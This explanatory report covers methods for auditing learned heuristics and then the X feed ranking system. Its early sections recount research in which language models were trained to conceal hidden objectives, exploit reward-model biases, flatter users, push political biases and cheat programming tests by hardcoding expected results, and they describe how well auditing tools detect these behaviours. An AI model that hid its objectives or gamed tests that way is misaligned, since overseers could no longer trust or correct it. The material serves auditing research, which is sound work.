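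### Planting a heuristic and looking for it

Zhong and colleagues could check the recovered rules because they had planted the true ones. With a real predictor, an auditor who finds no hidden heuristic can't tell whether the model has none or the methods missed one that exists.

Marks and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They used documents describing the behavior to train a chatbot to exploit the biases of reward models, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

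Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator. They trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned their behavior from 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in all.

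The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
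| Transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but only on a model that writes text, so they would be no use on a predictor that outputs only a score. The tools that read or change activations helped on some models and hurt on others.

How a model had learned its behavior affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest models, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone.

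Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed that units for the format of programming problems were active, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder.

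These success rates are generous because nine wrong guesses don't count against the investigator. But they may underrate the tools in another way, since failing to find a planted behavior is weak evidence against a tool if the behavior rarely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an unmodified Qwen model. Only seven showed their planted behavior in more than half of the responses meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the Qwen model did.

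### Whether planted rules are a fair test

A planted rule may be easier to find than one a model has learned from real data. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviors in small language models by seven methods. One behavior was a preference for Italian food, and another was mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. For each behavior, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. How well the auditing tools worked still varied widely with the method used to plant the behavior.

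Researchers usually plant a behavior by training a finished model almost entirely on examples of it. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a more realistic method, repeating a stage of the model's original training with the behavior worked into the data. An activation oracle identified the behavior in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the training methods. An engagement predictor learns its heuristics together from the same mixed set of headlines, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

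Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A model trained to keep a word secret represents the word even when nothing in the prompt relates to it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. A natural behavior is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the concept behind it doesn't stand out. If a predictor gives headlines about conflict higher scores, its activations will represent conflict when a headline mentions one, but they would do so even if conflict had no effect on the score.

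This may be why activation oracles and sparse autoencoders helped with planted behaviors but did not help when Karvonen and colleagues tested them on natural ones. Karvonen's team also reviewed four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had seemed to reveal why a model misbehaved, including the English prompt that got a Russian answer. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone.

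Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the models from *Pando* had lost some of their general ability. They then used a gentler method to retrain 80 of these models to follow the same rules. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general ability had recovered most, so its poor results on the original models were partly due to that loss.

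A fairer test for an engagement predictor would plant the heuristic in the recorded outcomes. The developer could raise the recorded clicks of headlines that mention an animal by 10%, but lower them by 10% when the headline is also about politics, and train the predictor as usual. Its pairwise accuracy on headlines with unaltered click counts should stay about the same. The auditor would examine this predictor and a normal one without knowing which was which. The developer could then measure the rate of false alarms, which AuditBench's scoring leaves out, by counting the heuristics that the auditor reports as planted in the normal predictor.

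Even finding the planted rules wouldn't prove that an audit can find everything a predictor has learned, because people plant rules that are easy to put into words. Failing to find one is more informative. If a method misses a simple planted rule of normal strength, no one should be reassured when it finds nothing in a real predictor.

### Training the predictor again

Two predictors can be equally accurate and have different heuristics. Suppose that almost every training headline with a number is a list, such as "7 ways to store onions". Of 40,000 headlines, 20 have a number but aren't lists, and 20 are lists without a number. If chance variation in a headline's popularity has a standard deviation of 1, the difference in average popularity between these two groups has a standard error of 0.32. The data are barely enough to tell whether a bonus of 0.4 comes from numbers or from lists.

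Chance events in training, such as the order of the headlines, may then determine which of the two gets the bonus. The resulting predictors would agree on 99.9% of headlines, so no ordinary accuracy test would distinguish them. But one would give "Senators clash over 3 budget amendments" a score of 1.4, and the other would give it 1.0. Researchers call this problem underspecification, because the training data don't specify which of several equally good models training will produce.

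An audit by controlled edits could find that numbers help in one predictor and make no difference in another trained on the same data, and both findings would be correct. Disagreement after retraining therefore doesn't show that an audit was wrong, only that its finding doesn't hold for every model trained on that data. If a platform retrains often, an audit of last month's predictor may not describe the current one.

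Before comparing predictors, the auditor should repeat the audit on the same predictor with new headlines. Two audits of the example predictor, each with 400 headlines, could easily differ by 0.08 in their estimates of conflict's average effect just because they sampled different headlines. Running the same edited headlines through every predictor removes most of this noise from the comparison.

There is little evidence on how much heuristics vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights could change a lot from run to run, but attention weights aren't heuristics. Szablewski and colleagues trained models on one planted behavior with the data in three different orders. The order hardly affected how often the models showed the behavior or how well the auditing tools worked. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers used training data meant to teach the behavior,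 and the tools were poor at finding it in every version. Heuristics learned from a few dozen headlines should vary much more.

Larger changes to training can have larger effects. Szablewski and colleagues ranked methods of planting a behavior by how easy the behavior was to find afterward, and the ranking sometimes changed when they switched to a different base model. Of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, some favored long answers and others favored short ones, though these were separate models and not retrained copies of one.

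A developer could train five copies of a predictor from different random starting points, confirm that they are about equally accurate, and run the same edits on all of them. With Ye and colleagues' method this would take fairly little compute, because training adjusts so few parameters. Agreement among the copies wouldn't show that they had learned a heuristic from the click data, since they could all have inherited it from the same base model, so the developer would have to vary the base model as well. Outsiders usually can't run this check because they can't retrain the predictor.

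### Whether readers share the heuristic

An audit can pass all these tests even if the predictor it describes is wrong about people. For some properties, the randomized headline tests in the Upworthy archive let auditors compare the predictor directly with what people clicked. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity. They registered their hypotheses before seeing the data.

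In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 views. A single test would need about 2 million views of each headline to detect such a difference reliably, hundreds of times as many as Upworthy's tests usually had.

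An auditor can check a predictor against this result. In the version of Jung and An's model trained on click counts, the click rate is σ(α + score), and for rates this low a relative rise of 2.3% corresponds to a score increase of about 0.023. If adding a negative word raised the score by 0.2, the predictor would be overestimating a real preference. If the score fell, the predictor would have the direction of the effect wrong, at least for Upworthy's readers.

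The comparison is only approximate, because headlines with more negative words may also differ in other ways. The dictionary also misclassifies some words. It counted "kind" as positive in "Actually Kind of Important", and "pretty", its second most common positive word, often means "fairly". Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

"Negative" is also a broad category. PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption study suggests* reports that the same researchers found that sad words raised clicks, while words for fear and joy lowered them. To their surprise, angry words had no significant effect. A predictor that predicted more clicks for every kind of negative word would match the average effect of negative words but get the effect of fear words wrong.

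Intuition and published advice are poor substitutes for such tests. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) collected the language features that earlier researchers and industry advisers considered important, checked with human judges that their software measured them properly, and tested them on thousands of Upworthy experiments. The features affected clicks overall, but the earlier research and advice were often no guide to whether a feature increased or reduced them. This is another reason to distrust a language model that explains its scores by repeating such advice.

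The advice can conflict, for example on length. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people judged shortened tweets more likely to succeed than the longer originals. In Robertson and colleagues' data, longer headlines got more clicks, and length had a larger effect than negative words. Gligorić and colleagues chose eight hypotheses of their own after studying a small part of the archive, and published them before the rest became available.

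They also show that a single property may explain little. In one of their examples, 12.3% of visitors clicked on one headline for an article and 5.5% clicked on another. Differences of 2.3% per word are far too small to explain that gap, so a short list of average effects will often fail to pick the better headline.

Results from one publisher may not hold for another. *Reading dies in complexity* used 7,371 headline experiments run at *The Washington Post* in 2021 and 2022 and concluded that readers prefer simple writing. At Upworthy, complexity had only a small negative effect in Robertson and colleagues' main analysis. It had no significant effect when they allowed the influence of emotional words to vary between stories.

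An effect can reverse from one setting to another. In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) used language models and other machine learning to generate hypotheses from more than 60,000 headlines. They then tested some of these hypotheses on 1,600 further headline experiments and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions increased engagement, and focusing on the positive side of human behavior reduced it. Mentioning a video, GIF or other media significantly increased engagement in one setting and significantly reduced it in the other.

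Movva and colleagues used HypotheSAEs to find that Upworthy headlines did better if they mentioned a video. A predictor trained on those headlines would probably learn to give higher scores to headlines containing the word "video", and an audit could confirm this heuristic by every test described here. A publisher that used the predictor for its social media posts could still lose readers by following the heuristic.

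## Auditing a platform's live ranking model: the case of X

A publisher can act directly on a headline predictor's score, but on a social platform the predictor is only one part of a larger system that also collects, filters and reorders posts. X has published much of the code for its system, and researchers have separately studied what its users see, so it is a good case for comparing what an auditor can learn from each kind of evidence.

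### How X scores a post

X's main feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts from strangers. X (2026) describes in its public repository how a model named Phoenix ranks both kinds together. Phoenix is a transformer whose code X ported from Grok-1, an openly released language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The system builds a feed in six steps:

1. One component fetches recent posts from followed accounts, and another searches the rest of X for posts whose vectors are close to the viewer's.
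2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
3. Phoenix takes the viewer's history of likes, replies and other actions and predicts how likely the viewer is to take each action on each remaining post.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. Further rules adjust the totals, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, and the system keeps the highest-scoring posts.
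6. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent content.

The fourth step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁P(like) + w₂P(reply) + w₃P(repost) + … + wₙP(report)

In May 2026 the documentation listed 15 actions. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

Phoenix scores many posts at once, but its attention mechanism makes it use only the viewer's information when scoring each post, not the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. An auditor can therefore change one input and attribute any difference in the prediction to that change.

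### What X released in 2026

X published the code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and Musk promised an update every four weeks. On May 15, X added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run. It has two transformer layers and represents each input as 256 numbers. A standard transformer with those dimensions has only about 1.6 million parameters, which would take less than 10 megabytes, but the download is about 3 gigabytes. Nearly all of it must therefore be something else, presumably tables of vectors for users, posts and authors.

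X released the ranking weights later, on August 13, along with code for filtering posts, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). In an interview quoted by Slashdot, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people outside the company can run the ranker and the scorer themselves.

Running a model from the repository shows how X ranks posts only if X uses the same model. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public code. Such a check would help an auditor more than the release of more code.

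### Chosen weights and learned predictions

X's employees choose the weights, and anyone can now read them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August code, counts about sixty predictions, each with its own weight. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about the early December release, the user Mick lists newer values and the history of one of them. Both are individuals' readings of the code, made with AI's help, but they agree where they overlap.

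| Predicted action | Weight in August | Weight in December |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

A mutual is someone the viewer follows who also follows the viewer. For other posts, a reply had a weight of 5 in August.

Dividing 234 by 0.5 gives 468, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. That misreads the formula, which uses the probability that this viewer will report the post and not the number of reports it has received. Suppose Phoenix gives a viewer a 4% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. With the August weights, and ignoring all other actions, the score is

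0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.020 + 0.050 − 0.023 = 0.047

The large weight on reports partly offsets their rarity. If the author were a mutual, the reply term would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 and the score would be 0.197, about four times as high.

The rules applied after the sum also affect the ranking. In August, X multiplied the scores of strangers' posts, and of replies and reposts from followed accounts, by 0.75. An author's second post in a feed kept 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. Another rule could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. X had written in May that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This fairly describes how Phoenix makes its predictions, but people still decide much of what happens to those predictions afterward.

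The weights also change often. By Mick's account, X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and early December. But X also raised the weight of a like, so over the whole period the penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. Anyone who follows only one weight can easily get the direction of a change wrong.

The ranking weights show that X rewards predicted replies, but nothing described so far shows which posts Phoenix predicts people will reply to. If Phoenix has learned that a certain viewer replies to insults, that heuristic is somewhere in its parameters and vectors, and even an auditor with the complete production model would have to find it by experiment.

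### Posts enter as identifiers, not words

A controlled experiment that edits a post's wording doesn't work on the version of Phoenix that X published in January, because the ranker doesn't take the text of posts as input. According to *Phoenix*, the documentation for that version, the ranker's inputs are the viewer, the posts in the viewer's history with their authors and the actions taken, the candidate posts with their authors, and the part of the app where each post appeared.

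The model receives users, posts and authors as hashes of their identification numbers. A hash function maps each number to a row of a table, which holds a vector learned in training. Mintlify's *Hash-based embeddings* quotes the code, which by default uses two hash functions for each kind of input. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and the two functions map post 7,384,201 to rows 201 and 47. The model looks up both vectors, joins them end to end and, as Mintlify shows for users, multiplies the result by a learned matrix to get a single vector. Another post might share row 201 but would rarely share both rows.

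If the auditor rewrites the post but keeps its number, the model looks up the same rows and gives exactly the same score. Publishing the new version as a separate post gives it a new number. The score will probably change, but only because the model then looks up different rows, and it would also change if the text were identical.

Phoenix uses the design of a language model to process sequences of actions, whereas a language model adapted to predict clicks processes the text of the headline. The name "Grok-based" makes this difference easy to miss. Phoenix can still learn that a viewer likes posts about football, but from who reacted to which posts rather than from the word "football".

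Wording still affects ranking in other ways. People react to what a post says, and their reactions train the vectors for the post and its author. The May release also includes a separate service that classifies content, for instance as spam or a violation of X's rules. According to Mick, X has labels for posts that push people to reply, and a post with such a label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active, because the public code lacks the last switch for it. Controlled edits would be useful for testing these classifiers, since they take the post's content as input. X could also add the text to Phoenix's inputs in any new version, so an audit should start by checking its current inputs.

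### What an auditor could change instead

An auditor who can run Phoenix can edit the viewer's history. For example, the auditor could take a viewer who has replied to ten posts by politicians of the other party, change those replies to likes or remove them, and score the same candidate posts again. If the predicted chance of replying to similar posts fell, the model would have learned that past replies to such posts predict more of them. The result could differ a lot between viewers, so the auditor would need to repeat the test on many histories.

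Replacing the author's hashes while keeping the post's would show how much of a prediction comes from who wrote the post. But it would pair a post with an author who never wrote it, and deleting words from a text has the same weakness of creating an input that never existed. It would be safer to use real posts and compare how much scores vary among posts by the same author with how much they vary between authors.

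A probe could test whether an author's party or language can be predicted from their vector. Removing the direction the probe finds would then show whether the model's predictions depend on that information.

To connect scores with words, an auditor could collect the text of many posts, score them all for the same viewers and look for concepts that go with high scores, as HypotheSAEs does for headlines. This would show only an association, because the auditor could not confirm it by editing the text. A topic might score well only because a few popular authors write about it. This problem should be worse than in headline models, because Phoenix takes the author as a direct input.

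An auditor could in principle run all of these tests on the small model from May. But its heuristics may not match those of the model that X runs, which presumably has many more layers and newer training data.

### Tracing the older code to its dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) systematically audited the code repository that X opened in 2023 and last updated in September 2025. They did not cover the 2026 repository, which appeared after they had started, and X's help pages still refer to the older one. The older repository has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from beginning to end.

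They used what they call a backwards walk. They listed the components that X had described as active or new, started from the code that assembles the finished feed, and followed each decision back to the code and data behind it. They set aside anything that the running feed could not reach. Each trail ended either inside the repository or at a dead end, where the code depends on something that X did not publish. They sorted the components into four classes:

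| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | The 48-hour age limit for posts |
| II | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor of 0.75 for strangers' posts, which X can override |
| III | Only a call to an outside service or model | The ranking model |
| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

One example follows a stranger's reply through the system. The limit on the reply's age is fully visible. An outside model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the code combines them using weights whose published values are all zero. The code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reply comes from a stranger, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply. Together these cut the score to 56% of its original value, unless X has set other values for the two factors. An auditor can therefore follow the reply's whole route but can't tell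 how high it would rank.

The 13 dead ends that Bekavac and Mayer found include the ranking models, the 30 ranking weights, the prompts and definitions behind the labels that Grok attaches to posts, and the process that selects evergreen posts for extra distribution. Most of the parts that decide which posts people see, and in what order, were among the least visible.

The check for unreachable code mattered because the 2025 update left in place parts of the 2023 system that the new feed doesn't use. These parts contain 36 references to settings that no longer exist, which look like dead ends. The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts are gone or inactive in the 2025 code. The checkmark became an input to the ranking model instead, so nobody outside X could tell how much it affected ranking.

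If the weights published in August 2026 are the ones X uses, one of the 13 dead ends is gone. Phoenix, an unused alternative in the 2025 code, is now the main ranker, so findings about the old model's inputs may not apply to it. The inputs in the January release, for example, include the author but not the checkmark. A model with a vector for every author could still learn to favor those who pay. The missing switch that Mick noticed is the same kind of gap that Bekavac and Mayer found in the older code.

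Reading the code X releases, however much of it there is, shows what the system could do, but not which parts X has turned on or how often a rule applies.

### What users' feeds show

Researchers can also start with the posts that people see. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A browser extension collected their For You feeds and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgments then labeled the values each post expressed.

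Epstein and colleagues estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. The feed favored a group of values that includes tradition, security and following rules (coefficient 0.133) and disfavored a group that includes caring and concern for others (−0.054).

They then compared these results with each participant's own ranking of the values. The accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the feed amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the participants' own, so on average it leaned slightly toward what they cared about less. The feed was worse aligned with Democrats, and the participants' own behavior suggested a reason:

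| Rank correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies didn't follow this pattern. According to X's 2023 documentation, a reply had up to 27 times the weight of a like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the ranker learns to predict such replies, and the feed shows more of these posts.

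A second, preregistered study largely replicated the results. The correlation between the values the feed amplified and users' own values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The 2024 feed therefore probably fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

The evidence for the feedback loop is much weaker. The extension recorded 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 replies if that share refers to these 961 actions. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. Their method also appears to estimate one set of amplified values for everyone, not a separate set for each user. If so, a feed that favored posts about tradition for all users would produce the gap between the parties, even if the ranker hadn't learned from each Democrat's arguments.

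Press accounts made the study's finding sound broader than it was. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, but in the study's own figures, likes and reposts were lower for such content.

### X's response, and what feeds can't reveal

X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied publicly. Bier agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds but said this was no longer true. A month earlier, X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

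The published weights allow a partial check. The code contains a change for mutuals' original posts, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes it as adding 15 to the normal reply weight of 5, which makes the weight 4 times as large, not 15 times. The change could plausibly still help, because it moves friends' posts above strangers' posts that get the same predictions. Finding out how much ragebait it removed would require data from feeds, not just the weights.

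Feeds have the opposite limitation, since they reflect everything the system does. Suppose the feed favors political arguments. Phoenix may predict a 2% chance of a reply where 1% would be accurate, or X may have set the reply weight at 10 instead of 5. Either way, the reply prediction adds 0.1 to the score (5 × 0.02 = 10 × 0.01), so the posts appear in the same order whether the cause is a heuristic Phoenix learned or a weight X's staff chose. The choice of candidate posts, the spam filters and the limit on posts per author also affect what appears. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that X can reuse a set of scored posts for three minutes and may reorder posts to place advertisements.

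The 2024 feeds also came from an older ranking system, so the study can't show what Phoenix has learned. But it gives an auditor of Phoenix a good hypothesis, which they could test directly by editing viewers' histories.

### What researchers can request under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a way to get information that X hasn't published. It has special rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. That helps users, but an auditor would learn little from an explanation such as "we consider how likely you are to reply."

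Article 40 goes further by letting vetted researchers request non-public data that they need to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or minors. A national regulator vets the applicants, who must belong to a research organization and be independent of commercial interests. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The article doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code.

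Access to the data depends partly on what it will be used for. A marketing firm that wants to know which posts do well has no right to it, and a researcher with the same question would have to connect the question to a systemic risk. The feedback loop that Epstein and colleagues propose could qualify as such a risk, since it concerns public debate.

Bekavac and Mayer list what would resolve their findings, including the first and third requests below. The other two requests follow from how Phoenix works.

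| Open question | What to request |
|---|---|
| Does a paid checkmark raise a post's score? | Scores for matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off |
| Do angry replies bring more posts of the same kind? | Predictions for the same posts with and without those replies in the viewer's history |
| Which posts lose views because of Grok's labels? | The prompts, the definitions, the error rates and a sample of stored labels |
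| Does the public code match the live system? | Dated settings, and the predictions and final scores behind a random sample of feeds |

If the checkmark is no longer an input, the first request won't work as written. The auditor could instead ask for the scores of each author's posts from shortly before and after they started paying, though authors may also change how they post at that time. For Grok's labels, the auditor needs the stored results more than access to the model, because running the model again on the same post may produce a different label.

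The last request is probably the most useful. With both the predictions and the weights, an auditor could recompute each score and check whether the published rules reproduce the order of the feed. Any mismatch would point to a rule missing from the public code. The predictions would also let the auditor separate what Phoenix has learned from what X's staff have chosen, which isn't possible from feeds alone.

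Researchers' legal right to a platform's data doesn't guarantee them quick access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

### Whether disclosure helps people game the ranking

The main objection to publishing this information is that people will use it to get views they wouldn't otherwise earn, and people do try. Within days of the August release, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) passed on advice about working within the system. Mick's thread ends with long lists of what helps and hurts a post's ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* raised the same concern about the 2023 release, which predates Phoenix.

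The risk that people will game the ranking depends on what a platform discloses. Knowing that a reply has ten times the weight of a like doesn't tell anyone how to make Phoenix predict a reply. If the model doesn't take the text as input, a special phrase or extra spacing can't raise its prediction directly, though such tricks can raise a reward model's score. The person posting has to get people to reply. Some will do that with insults or empty questions, which is harmful, but they could have guessed that replies help, and the 2023 release had already given replies a high weight.

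Exact thresholds are easier to exploit. Someone who knows that X gives extra exposure to authors with fewer than 1,000 followers could open many small accounts. Publishing a spam filter's prompts and cutoffs is even riskier, because a spammer could adjust a message until it passed. Groups of accounts that reply to each other could also influence what Phoenix learns, but they could try this without the published weights.

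X's labels for posts that push people to reply, which Mick dates to November 19, might be a response to gaming after the August release. The timing is weak evidence, because people were writing such posts long before the release. X could test this better than anyone else by counting these posts before and after August 13.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because people without current numbers rely on old ones. Epstein and colleagues had to use the 2023 ratio of 27 to 1 for replies and likes, while the ratio in the August 2026 code was 10 to 1. Without current numbers, it would also have been impossible to check Bier's "15x".

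The case for publishing the main weights, with dates, therefore seems strong. They are choices about what the platform rewards, and a manipulator who knows them gains little over one who guesses. Publishing spam filters and exact cutoffs would help manipulators more. For those, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers a compromise, because vetted researchers can examine them without making them public.
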